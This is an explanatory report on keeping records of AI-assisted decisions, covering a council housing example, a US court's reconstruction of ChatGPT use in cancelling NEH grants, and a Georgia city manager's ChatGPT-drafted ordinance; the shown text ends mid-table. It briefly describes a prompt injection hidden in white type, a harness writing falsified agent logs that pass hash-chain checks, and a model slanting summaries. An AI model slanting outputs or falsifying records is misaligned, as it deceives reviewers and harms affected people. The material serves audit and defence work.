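# Keeping records of AI-assisted decisions for later review

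## What a later reviewer needs from a record

Officials, doctors, police officers and companies increasingly use AI systems to help make decisions about other people. Months or years later, a court, an auditor or the person affected sometimes asks how a decision was made, and whoever has to answer depends on the records kept at the time. Record-keeping for this purpose is much older than AI. Queen Mary University of London's *ISO 15489*, a summary of the international standard on records management, defines records as information that people and organisations keep as evidence when they do business or meet legal duties. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this record-keeping harder because a model can't be called as a witness and may answer the same question differently the next time.

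Suppose a housing officer at an English council has sixty applications for eight flats. She gives the files to a language model and asks it to rank the applicants by need. It returns a ranked list with a short summary of each household. She corrects two summaries, rewrites a third and signs the allocation. A year later an applicant whom she refused complains, and a reviewer who had no part in the decision opens the file. It contains the application forms, the council's allocation policy and the signed summary. This is a retrospective review, an examination of a decision after the event by someone who did not make it, and the reviewer has six questions to answer:

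1. What did the officer ask for? "Rank by need" and "rank by who can move in soonest" produce different lists.
2. What material reached the model? The complainant's medical letter may have gone in with the rest, or the officer may have left it out.
3. What did the model return, including any versions she threw away?
4. What did she do with it? She may have read all sixty forms herself, or only tidied the wording.
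5. Who else knew that a model had done the ranking?
6. Would the outcome have been different without it?

English law already points a reviewer towards several of these. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws on the law that governs public bodies, under which courts mostly examine how a decision was made rather than whether the outcome was right. A nominated decision-maker may take advice but may not delegate the whole decision, and must weigh all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer who has a record of what went into the model, what came out and what the housing officer did next can check whether she followed both rules, even without understanding how the model works inside.

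Cobbe and colleagues insist that this record cover what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. A council manual that tells officers to check every AI summary is not evidence that an officer checked a particular one, and neither is a click on an "approve" button. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a logged confirmation establishes only that something happened in an interface under somebody's account. It does not show what the person understood.

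The question of what would have happened without the model differs from the others because it concerns an event that never took place, so no record can contain the answer. The reviewer can only estimate it, perhaps from a note the officer made of her own view before she saw the list, or from a rerun, in which someone gives the model the recorded input again, either unchanged or with one thing altered. A rerun gives evidence only about the model's ranking, not about whether the officer would have followed a different one.

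### The parts of an exchange with a language model

The officer saw a text box and a reply. Several other things lay between them, and a mistake can enter through any of them.

The model version is the exact release that produced the answer. Providers replace models, sometimes without changing the product's name. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer or operator, often unseen by the user. If the council's software supplier had added a line favouring applicants who can move within a fortnight, the officer might never have learned of it. The prompt is the text and files that a person or program gives the model, here her request and the sixty applications. Software around the model may add retrieved documents, such as passages from the allocation policy, possibly from last year's edition. The model may also make tool calls, which are requests for another program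 to do something, such as look up rent arrears, and the result comes back as more text. Some models write reasoning text before they answer. Whether that text is faithful, meaning that it reports the considerations that produced the answer, is a separate problem. The output is whatever the model returns, including drafts that nobody uses.

In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that software joins these pieces into a single sequence for each call to the model. The officer's own sentence may be a tiny part of that sequence. The list grows when the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions instead of giving one reply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers of agents to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including the plans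 an agent rejected.

Ordinary technical logging captures far less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a convention still in development for logging model calls uniformly, recommends fields for the model that answered, the settings, and the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in and out. Recording the system instructions, input and output is opt-in, with warnings that they may contain sensitive information. A council that logged only the default fields could prove that its software had sent a certain model 90,000 tokens and received 4,000 back, but it could not produce any of the text.

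### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T*, the temperature, is a setting. The software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example from customer support in which four possible next steps are scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the model looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks a clarifying question with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. About one customer in fifty is therefore refused on the same input. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking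 up the order to 0.869, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, a small early difference can change the rest of the answer.

At temperature zero the software normally takes the top-scoring token every time, which removes the random draw, but the text can still change. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so the rounding. That is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on this variability, cites measurements in which accuracy on one set of tests moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. The text can also change because the policy page has a new edition or the arrears database holds this year's figures.

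If nobody kept the output the officer read, a reviewer cannot recover it by running her prompt again a year later. With the original input, settings and tool results on file, the reviewer can at least rerun the prompt many times to estimate how often the model places the complainant near the bottom.

### Logs, audit trails, explanations and decision records

The terms "audit log" and "audit trail" are used loosely. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an audit log as a chronological record of system activities, and the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, treats "audit trail" as another name for the same thing. It helps to distinguish the two. A log is a time-ordered list of events that a system writes automatically. An audit trail is a set of linked logs and documents that lets a reviewer trace who or what did each step.

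Most of the work in preparing a record for review is linking information kept in different places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and settings applied, and who had approved the deployment. In many organisations, those facts are in developers' tools, configuration files and email threads that nobody has linked.

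The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, lists six types of explanation in *What goes into an explanation?*, among them the reasons for a decision, the data behind it and the people responsible. Where a person played a meaningful part, the organisation must also make clear how and why that person reached a judgement with the AI's help. The ICO sensibly tells organisations to fit the explanation to its audience. An explanation therefore cannot stand in for a record, since a refused applicant and a council's auditor should be told different things about the same facts.

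Explanations also tend to arrive late. Brandes (2026) notes in *Record Sufficiency* that the US Supreme Court in 2020 confined review of a government agency's action to the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and treated later reasons as suspect. Reasons given promptly can still lack detail. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act after restricting content or accounts. Only two included free text on why the case was open to doubt, what the decision depended on, whether anyone could re-derive it, or how to challenge it. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the count is rough.

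A decision record is everything kept about one decision: the question, the evidence, the AI's part, the human judgement and the outcome. Brandes uses the term more narrowly, for the document that fixes who settled an open question, under which rule and within what limits, and observes that organisations usually keep the inputs and the result but lose the step between them. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, compared an ordinary log of approvals and rejections with a purpose-built record of the decision. The log contained answers to two of six questions an auditor might ask, and the record contained answers to all six. The system's designers chose the questions, which favours their record, but the cause of the gap is general. Software that receives one proposal and accepts or rejects it has no alternatives to log, and a reviewer of the housing case will want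 to know about alternatives.

### Error and manipulation

If the complaint is justified and the ranking was wrong, the cause may have been error or manipulation, which means deliberately steering a decision by hidden or misleading means. In the case of error, the model may have overlooked the medical letter or treated two households with the same surname as one, and the officer did not notice. In the case of manipulation, the officer could have repeated her request until a friend ranked first and saved only the last version. An applicant could have uploaded a letter with a line in white type instructing the model to rate that household as most urgent. The model could also have slanted its summaries towards a particular result.

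To find an error, the reviewer mostly compares the input with the output. For example, a letter may be in the input but missing from the summary, and nobody had a motive to alter either one. To detect manipulation, the reviewer also needs the files exactly as the model received them, because text hidden in white type doesn't show on a printed page. The reviewer needs discarded outputs too, since a ranking that looks innocent on its own looks suspicious if it was the last of eleven. Messages that bear on what people knew and intended also matter. The person or system that writes the record may be the one manipulating the result.

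In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that last problem on AI agents. The software that runs an agent, called its harness, also records what the agent did. In all sixteen agent frameworks the researchers inspected, only the harness wrote this record. They made one harness keep false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. They also gave it a hash chain, which links entries so that later changes can be detected. The chain correctly verified in all 28 runs, because the records were already false when the harness wrote them.

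Careful reading did not reliably expose altered records. One AI reader flagged 49% of records with a single altered passage and 5% of clean ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Another AI reader flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Comparing each record with a second account, which the researchers' own system kept outside the harness, worked far better. On one set of runs, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were all software repairs in a laboratory. A council that rents its AI tool would need to get such an outside account from its supplier or its own network.

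Zhao proves a related asymmetry between refuting a claim and confirming it. One authenticated email is enough to refute the claim that a person approved every email an agent sent, if a complete register of approvals does not include it. Confirming the claim takes evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email, which the audited party's own log cannot provide. In the housing office, a single saved message might prove that somebody steered the ranking, but clearing the officer would take a full record from a source she did not control.

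### Four properties of a record

A reviewer can judge records as different as a clinic's notes, a police file and a cockpit recording by four properties: completeness, contemporaneity, integrity and usability. Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1:2017* (2017), the Australian edition of the records-management standard, has a similar list (authenticity, reliability, integrity and "useability"). None of the four depends on whether the decision was right. As Brandes puts it, a sound record of a wrong decision allows a reviewer to find the error.

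A complete record holds the material needed to answer all six of the reviewer's questions, including text the officer never typed and outputs she never used. A form that looks full is poor evidence of completeness. The basic automatic check on Brandes's own record format accepted a record that left the fields for the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route of challenge empty. Some gaps are legitimate, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a record distinguish evidence withheld by policy from evidence the system never captured. A reviewer can still ask for evidence that was withheld.

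A contemporaneous record is one written when the decision was made. Memory is a poor substitute, and AI use seems to make it worse. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up ideas and write a sentence on each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they asked participants whether each idea and sentence had come from them or the chatbot. When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than for wholly human work. When the person had supplied the idea and the AI had written the sentence, they were 86% lower. People also overrated their own accuracy. These were short exercises with no stakes, but the housing officer's edited summary is the same kind of mixed work, and the complaint reaches her after a year.

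A record has integrity if nobody has altered or removed anything since it was made, or if it is tamper-evident, meaning that a reviewer can detect such changes. This protection is rare for AI agents, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) found it in only two of the approaches it surveyed. An intact record can still be false, as the records in *Hearsay* show. False records can come from people as well as software, and Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records.

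A record is usable if the reviewer can find the material, open it and make sense of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against storing what a system observed and how it interpreted the observation in the same message field, because later readers then mistake the interpretation for fact. The more common worry is volume. Cobbe and colleagues argue that indiscriminate recording can hide things as effectively as secrecy does, and that records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to need them. These requirements conflict with completeness. A record with sixty application files, every discarded draft and several thousand lines of log might be complete but too long for a reviewer who has a week to report.

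## A US court reconstructs how ChatGPT was used to cancel grants

In early April 2025, US government staff cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers, museums and research institutions. Congress founded the NEH in 1965, and the agency had rarely revoked a grant. An official who had worked there for about twenty years could remember only "a couple" of cases. Three scholarly societies led by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) sued, as did the Authors Guild with seven grantees. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in New York ruled in their favour.

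At first the government produced no document written at the time to explain how it had chosen which grants to cancel. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon pieced the method together from spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony. She was in the same position as the reviewer of the housing officer's file, except that she could order people to hand over what was missing.

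### From a keyword list to a cancellation letter

Early in 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff began by rating each grant's connection with those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. They covered grants awarded since January 2021 and did not cancel any at this stage.

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders. Both worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had set up that January to cut spending. They were in their twenties and had no experience in government or awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad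 Grants".

Fox then turned to grants that NEH staff had marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet, with a standard prompt that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. ACLS, which published a list of the exhibits, says there were 1,162 descriptions. Its version of the prompt includes a sentence McMahon does not quote, which tells ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

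One description was for "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry pressed American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT classed the project as DEI. The recorded rationale is that the industry had influenced municipal officials to favour plastics, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes. The rationale ends with the tag "#DEI", but nothing else in it concerns diversity, equity or inclusion. Another grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT classed the film as DEI because it "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights".

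Fox pasted the answers word for word into spreadsheets and merged them with the staff ratings. The spreadsheets had one column for yes or no and another headed "DEI Rationale". According to ACLS, he simply marked every grant that NEH staff had flagged as involving DEI.

The merged lists went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he later testified that he did not think AI was a suitable tool for the job. On 1 April he emailed Fox that funding should continue for any project whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, and added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Their lists included about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived.

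Fox sent the notices from an address outside the NEH, with McDonald's typed signature. The version that McMahon reproduces gives three reasons: the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, the NEH was redirecting its money to the president's agenda, and the grant "materially fails to comply" with its own terms. DOGE had not found that any particular grantee had broken those terms. This version mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. A grantee who kept the letter therefore had a contemporaneous, signed record that was wrong about who had made the decision and why.

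### What the files held and what witnesses added

| Step | Surviving files | Testimony and admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | The word list and the sorted grants | Fox ran the words through every description; the headings reflected his and Cavanaugh's "subjective" views |
| ChatGPT | The descriptions, the answers and the rationales | Fox gave no definition of DEI and took no step to prevent discrimination by race |
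| Human reading | No sign of any | Neither man looked at the grant applications |
| Merged list | Successive spreadsheets | McDonald agreed that Fox appeared to have copied the results across |
| Acting chairman | His email of 1 April | He did not know about ChatGPT |
| Letters | The notices and Fox's report of sending them | DOGE staff, not McDonald, had typed the signature |

McMahon's reconstruction relied mostly on the spreadsheets, in which Fox kept ChatGPT's answers beside the descriptions. McMahon could read the input and output grant by grant, including where the answer was no. That is better evidence of a model's output than many organisations would have. It survived because Fox needed a spreadsheet to get through the job, and there is no sign that he was thinking of a later reviewer.

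But some of the files would have misled McMahon without the witnesses' testimony. On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House or the president's budget office, and that the line was a tactic to hurry McDonald along. The emails were equally useful for checking the testimony. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon did not believe him, because his own email contradicted this and he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

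Both kinds of evidence seem to lack several facts. McMahon names no model version and cites no export of Fox's chats, and ACLS's list of 39 exhibits includes neither. No one wrote down what "DEI" should mean for this exercise, and the government admitted that Fox was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

These gaps make it hard to explain even a single row. The plastics rationale is almost 180 characters long, exceeding the limit of 120, and it opens with "This description", a phrase the longer version of the prompt rules out. Either ChatGPT failed to follow its instructions or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. The chats would show which prompt produced the answer, but the spreadsheet doesn't.

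They would also help assess McMahon's own suggestion that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them. She thinks this would hardly be surprising. It is plausible if Fox pasted hundreds of descriptions into one long conversation, because the earlier exchanges would have been part of the input for each new one, but less so if he opened a new chat every time. Rerunning the prompt could test whether its wording produced the answers, but only if someone knew which model to run.

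The hardest question is whether ChatGPT changed the outcome. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE identified as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone. If the cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, about 420 were cancelled without that label. McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate", and another NEH official, Adam Wolfson, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to cancel grants that merely failed to fit the new administration's priorities. So a "No" from ChatGPT can't have protected a grant much, and many of the grants with a "Yes" might have been cancelled anyway. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI. That sounds more like asking for reasons than for a decision, although NEH staff had not flagged the grants in question.

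### How the method came to light

When someone challenges a US agency's decision in court, the judge normally works from the administrative record. McMahon uses an established definition of that record: "all documents and materials directly or indirectly considered by agency decisionmakers". The agency itself assembles and certifies the record. Ordinarily no witnesses testify, and the challenger has to accept the record largely as the agency provides it.

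The companion rule, that courts judge an agency only on the reasons it gave when it acted, comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had refused to let a utility company's managers keep the benefit of shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission said it was applying principles courts had already laid down. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order and declined to uphold it on other grounds that the Commission's lawyers raised later. The rule still allows an agency to reconsider and reach the same result for different reasons. The Commission did this, giving fuller reasons of its own, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

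Both rules apply to AI-assisted decisions. If an official relied on a model's output, that output belongs in the record because the official considered it. If the agency took its reason for the decision from the output, it cannot later substitute a better reason. But a court can apply either rule only if it knows that the output exists and where it came from.

The court in the NEH case did not know at first that ChatGPT had written some of the text in the record. The government filed its administrative record in September 2025. McMahon counts 27 documents in it, while the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case history with the court's docket, lists 23. All of them came from the NEH and none from DOGE. One was a spreadsheet, which the plaintiffs attached to a letter to the court on 30 September. McMahon's final opinion quotes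 the DEI rationales in it. The court had the rationales months before anyone produced a document showing that ChatGPT had written them, and until then a reader would naturally have assumed that an official had written them in a hurry.

The source emerged through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Challenges to agency decisions usually proceed without discovery, and the government argued that this one should too. McMahon disagreed, partly because the plaintiffs also claimed a violation of their constitutional right to free speech. In December 2025 she ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered a search that included DOGE and other agencies. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January. It withheld 96 as privileged, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that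 she ordered it to release them all. Lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson between 23 and 30 January 2026, more than nine months after the letters went out.

The new evidence changed the result on at least one claim. In July 2025, before discovery, McMahon found that the plaintiffs were unlikely to show that DOGE had acted without legal authority. In May 2026 she ruled for them on the same claim and treated the facts as beyond serious dispute.

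Discovery is a poor substitute for keeping a record. Here it took two lawsuits with well-organised plaintiffs and a judge willing to overrule the government repeatedly. Few people who lose a single grant, let alone a flat, could get that far. Discovery also recovers only what someone has kept. ACLS and its fellow societies asked for sanctions, alleging that McDonald, Cavanaugh and Fox had failed to preserve messages on the encrypted app Signal and other communications.

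The federal rule on lost electronic evidence covers material that a party should have kept because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one. A court can impose the most severe penalties, such as presuming that the lost material was damaging, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. McMahon assumed, without deciding, that some messages had been lost through carelessness and could not be replaced. She still refused the request because the plaintiffs had shown neither harm to their case nor intent. It remains unknown whether anyone deleted messages and what those messages contained.

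### The three grounds of the ruling

Accounts of the ruling differ on who decided to cancel the grants. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* says McDonald cancelled them based on information from subordinates. Judge McMahon found that DOGE made the decision and that McDonald's name on the letters was a "fig leaf". She ruled against the government on three grounds.

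DOGE acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. Congress had given authority over NEH funding to the agency's chairperson, and no statute gave DOGE power to end a grant. The important evidence on this point was who drew up the lists, who overruled whom and who sent the letters. This ground would probably have succeeded even if Fox had never used ChatGPT.

The cancellations also violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. NEH grants pay for private expression, and McMahon held that the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes the views expressed. The prompt, which asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI, was direct evidence of the criterion used, and in her view its only possible purpose was to find disfavoured viewpoints. She found that targeting grants for their association with the Biden administration was a second First Amendment violation.

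Finally, McMahon found that the government had denied equal protection under the Fifth Amendment by classifying grants according to race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. She relied on the keyword list and hundreds of the rationales, and compared two projects for veterans. ChatGPT classed discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences as DEI because they would recognise those veterans' contributions. It answered no for a reading programme serving veterans and others in West Texas, explaining that the project "focuses on veterans". Fox's testimony showed that ChatGPT was not alone in drawing such distinctions. Asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

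McMahon based the judgment on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of legal authority. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute courts usually apply when asking whether an agency acted arbitrarily. The ruling therefore does not establish that an agency acts unlawfully whenever it relies on a chatbot's unchecked answer. *Chenery*'s principle helped to get the evidence disclosed, but it was not a basis for the judgment.

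### The government's case and the appeal

The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It argued that the dispute was really about contracts and belonged in a different court, that McDonald had been the final decision-maker, and that the government need not subsidise every kind of speech. It denied using classifications based on protected characteristics to cancel grants.

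The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. It said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the relevant context in the grant descriptions, and that its answers were an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", since DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers as its own. Neither Fox nor the government could point to one case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant. A few dated notes recording such cases would have given the government's lawyers evidence to cite. If Fox did check any answers, he left no record of it, and the court treated them as unchecked.

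McMahon's order permanently bars the government from enforcing the cancellations, requires it to rescind them and forbids it to give the money to others. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August. McMahon has also ordered the government to set aside 2.5% of the funds for possible lawyers' fees. ACLS and the other societies are pursuing a separate appeal over the closing of NEH offices and programmes.

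The appeal judges will work from the record on appeal, which consists of the papers and exhibits filed in the trial court, the transcripts and the docket. They can disagree with McMahon about the law or decide that the evidence does not support a finding, but they do not normally take new evidence. If Fox's chats were found, the government could not simply add them to the record, so the gaps in what the trial court saw will probably remain.

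### Judges who use AI themselves

A judge's decision is better documented than most, because the parties' arguments are on file and the judgment gives reasons. But the judge's notes, drafts and conversations with clerks are not part of the record, and a judge who consulted a chatbot might well think that exchange should be left out too. Some countries have begun to make rules about this.

In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, was deciding whether a health insurer should waive charges for an autistic child's treatment. He put questions to ChatGPT and copied the questions and answers into his judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. It found that he had not handed the decision over to the model, since he had reached his conclusion and given reasons for it before consulting ChatGPT, and that he had not violated the right to due process.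 The court then set out principles for other judges. Judges must not let AI replace their own reasoning, and they must verify what it produces. They must also disclose that they used it, how far and at what point in the proceedings, so that the parties can challenge it.

In Brazil, a judge who uses generative AI to help draft a decision may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically register the use either way, for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. Both rules are in Resolution 615 of March 2025, from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts.

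The Brazilian rule does not depend on a judge's memory or candour, but a litigant who reads the judgment may have no reason to ask for an audit, much as the NEH's grantees had no reason to ask about ChatGPT. The rule also requires only that the system register the use, and an auditor could not tell what a judge asked a drafting tool from an entry showing only that the judge used it on a certain day. The Cartagena judge's method was cruder, but anyone who doubted his ruling could read the whole exchange.

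## A city manager's ChatGPT history and the US National Archives' rules

Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia, adopted a law in March 2026 that ChatGPT had mostly written. The official responsible was Lee Spell, who has been Kingsland's city manager since 2014, hired to run the administration for the elected council. Unlike the Cartagena judge, Spell did not publish his exchange with the model, and at least one council member did not know who had drafted the text. The method became public because Spell later gave a journalist his whole ChatGPT history.

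The journalist, Steven Hsieh, wanted to know how governments use chatbots to write laws, so in autumn 2026 he sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, as he recounts in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Some refused, citing legal privilege, and many were still searching when he published. A handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Spell exported everything in his free account, a total of 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, or nearly two a day.

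Unlike the scholars who lost their NEH grants, Hsieh did not have to sue. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a person needs no special interest in public records to ask to inspect them under Georgia's Open Records Act. But only one of the many governments replied in full, so nobody can tell how typical Spell's habits are, especially since officials who felt less comfortable about their chats had more reason to refuse.

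### From the prompt to the repeal

Spell had "started hearing some chatter" about a possible data centre, and Kingsland had no building standards for one. He found rules that DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, was considering. On 23 December 2025 he gave them to ChatGPT and told it to "rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It went on to write or edit most of the final ordinance, including the preamble, the noise limits and the rules for testing generators.

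The council adopted the ordinance on 9 March by three votes to none, with one member absent. Spell was the official who had submitted it. Before the vote, one member praised the "really good work" and admitted not knowing who had put it together.

The ordinance had faults that nobody caught in time. It confined data centres of more than 100,000 square feet to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone, as Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) notes in its summary of Hsieh's findings. It also let the city manager waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. The city had also not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision.

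Eleven days after the vote, Florida businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Local opposition grew, and the commander of the nearby naval submarine base asked the mayor to delay. Tovey withdrew on 4 May, hours before the planning board was due to meet, according to The Current's *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (2026).

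By then the city had published a notice in which Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight". News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that the notice proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days while the city consulted residents. The council later rescinded it, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026). Kingsland had copied the ordinance from DeKalb's proposed rules, which DeKalb's commissioners had meanwhile rejected unanimously on 23 June, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026).

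### What the transcripts add to the minutes

Council minutes normally show who submitted an ordinance and how members voted. A resident who read the minutes and the final ordinance would not have learned that Spell started with another county's draft or that ChatGPT did most of the rewriting.

The transcripts can also help trace individual mistakes. A November 2025 version of DeKalb County's *An Ordinance to Amend Chapter 27, Article 4 and Article 9* (2025) refers to the county's "M-2 (Heavy Industrial)" district, so the nonexistent zone probably came from there. Spell may have used a different version, but a reviewer can check because his prompt includes the text he pasted. The same check would show whether the manager's power to waive the cooling rule came from DeKalb, ChatGPT or Spell himself, which matters because a clause that gives the city manager more discretion looks worse if the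 city manager asked for it.

Spell also followed ChatGPT's suggestions on an ordinance about backflow, in which dirty water runs back into the drinking supply. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge, and he did not recognise another fee. Anyone reading the minutes would assume that somebody at the city had thought these charges were needed.

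The exchange that drew the most attention came after the data centre vote. In April, Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, an environmental group, and learned there that the city had missed the hearing. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

Spell wrote this weeks after the vote, so however damning it looks, it is evidence only of how he handled the omission, not of why there was no hearing. He might have been hiding a breach, or unwilling to admit to one that he doubted, and he maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. Floore was with Spell when he found out there had been no hearing, so the email can hardly have misled her about that. To judge whether it was misleading in other ways, a reviewer would compare the wording he pasted in, ChatGPT's version and the message he sent.

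Two public broadcasters in Washington state, Cascade PBS and KNKX, obtained thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT logs. In one log, a mayor's assistant asked for a letter supporting a Native American nation's grant application. Reporters compared ChatGPT's text with the final letter and found that about half the letter's sentences fully or partly matched, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025).

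Spell says ChatGPT took routine work off his hands and let him "get out in the field" to help manage construction projects. Kingsland has a small staff, and he often does jobs that a larger city would give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. This is a believable reason for using a chatbot so heavily, but it also means he often had no specialist to ask who might have caught a missing hearing or an imaginary zone.

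The transcripts do not show how carefully anyone checked the drafts. Spell could have read them on paper, called a lawyer or discussed them with the planning staff, and none of that would appear in ChatGPT. A typed "yes" does not show how long he spent reading. If a clause went from the chat into the city code unchanged, he may have checked it carefully or never looked at it.

The mistakes are better evidence, because anyone who compared the draft with Kingsland's list of zones would probably have noticed the missing zone. Mila Gascó-Hernández, a University at Albany researcher who studies how local governments use AI, told Hsieh that she sees government staff use a chatbot's output without reading it, checking it or adapting it to local conditions. Kingsland's errors are consistent with this but can't prove that it happened there.

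Spell also made the export himself. If he had deleted a chat beforehand, it would probably be missing from the export, and the city had no copy of its own to compare it with. Nothing in Hsieh's account suggests that he deleted any.

### The National Archives memo

A federal official who used ChatGPT as Spell did might not have had to keep most of these exchanges. On 21 August 2026, the National Archives and Records Administration, which oversees US government records, issued guidance numbered AC 11.2026, with a covering note titled *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026). *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* starts from the principle that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself" create a federal record.

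The reasoning begins with the statute, which sets two conditions for recorded information to be a federal record. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business. It must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the agency did or because the information is valuable. An employee's prompt can meet the first condition but not the second.

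The National Archives reads "received" narrowly. A federal agency has not necessarily received text just because a company's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, retains it. The agency has received the text once someone downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. The National Archives reads "appropriate for preservation" more broadly, to cover anything the agency needs to keep for legal or business reasons, even if no existing policy mentions it.

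Agencies are then to look at the circumstances. They should ask whether they used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into their systems or had control of it, and whether some other obligation requires them to keep it. The guidance gives these factors no weights or order, and each agency makes its own determination. The examples are more definite:

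| Material | Probably a record | Probably not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Staff save them in an agency system and circulate them or use them officially | An employee keeps them only for personal convenience |
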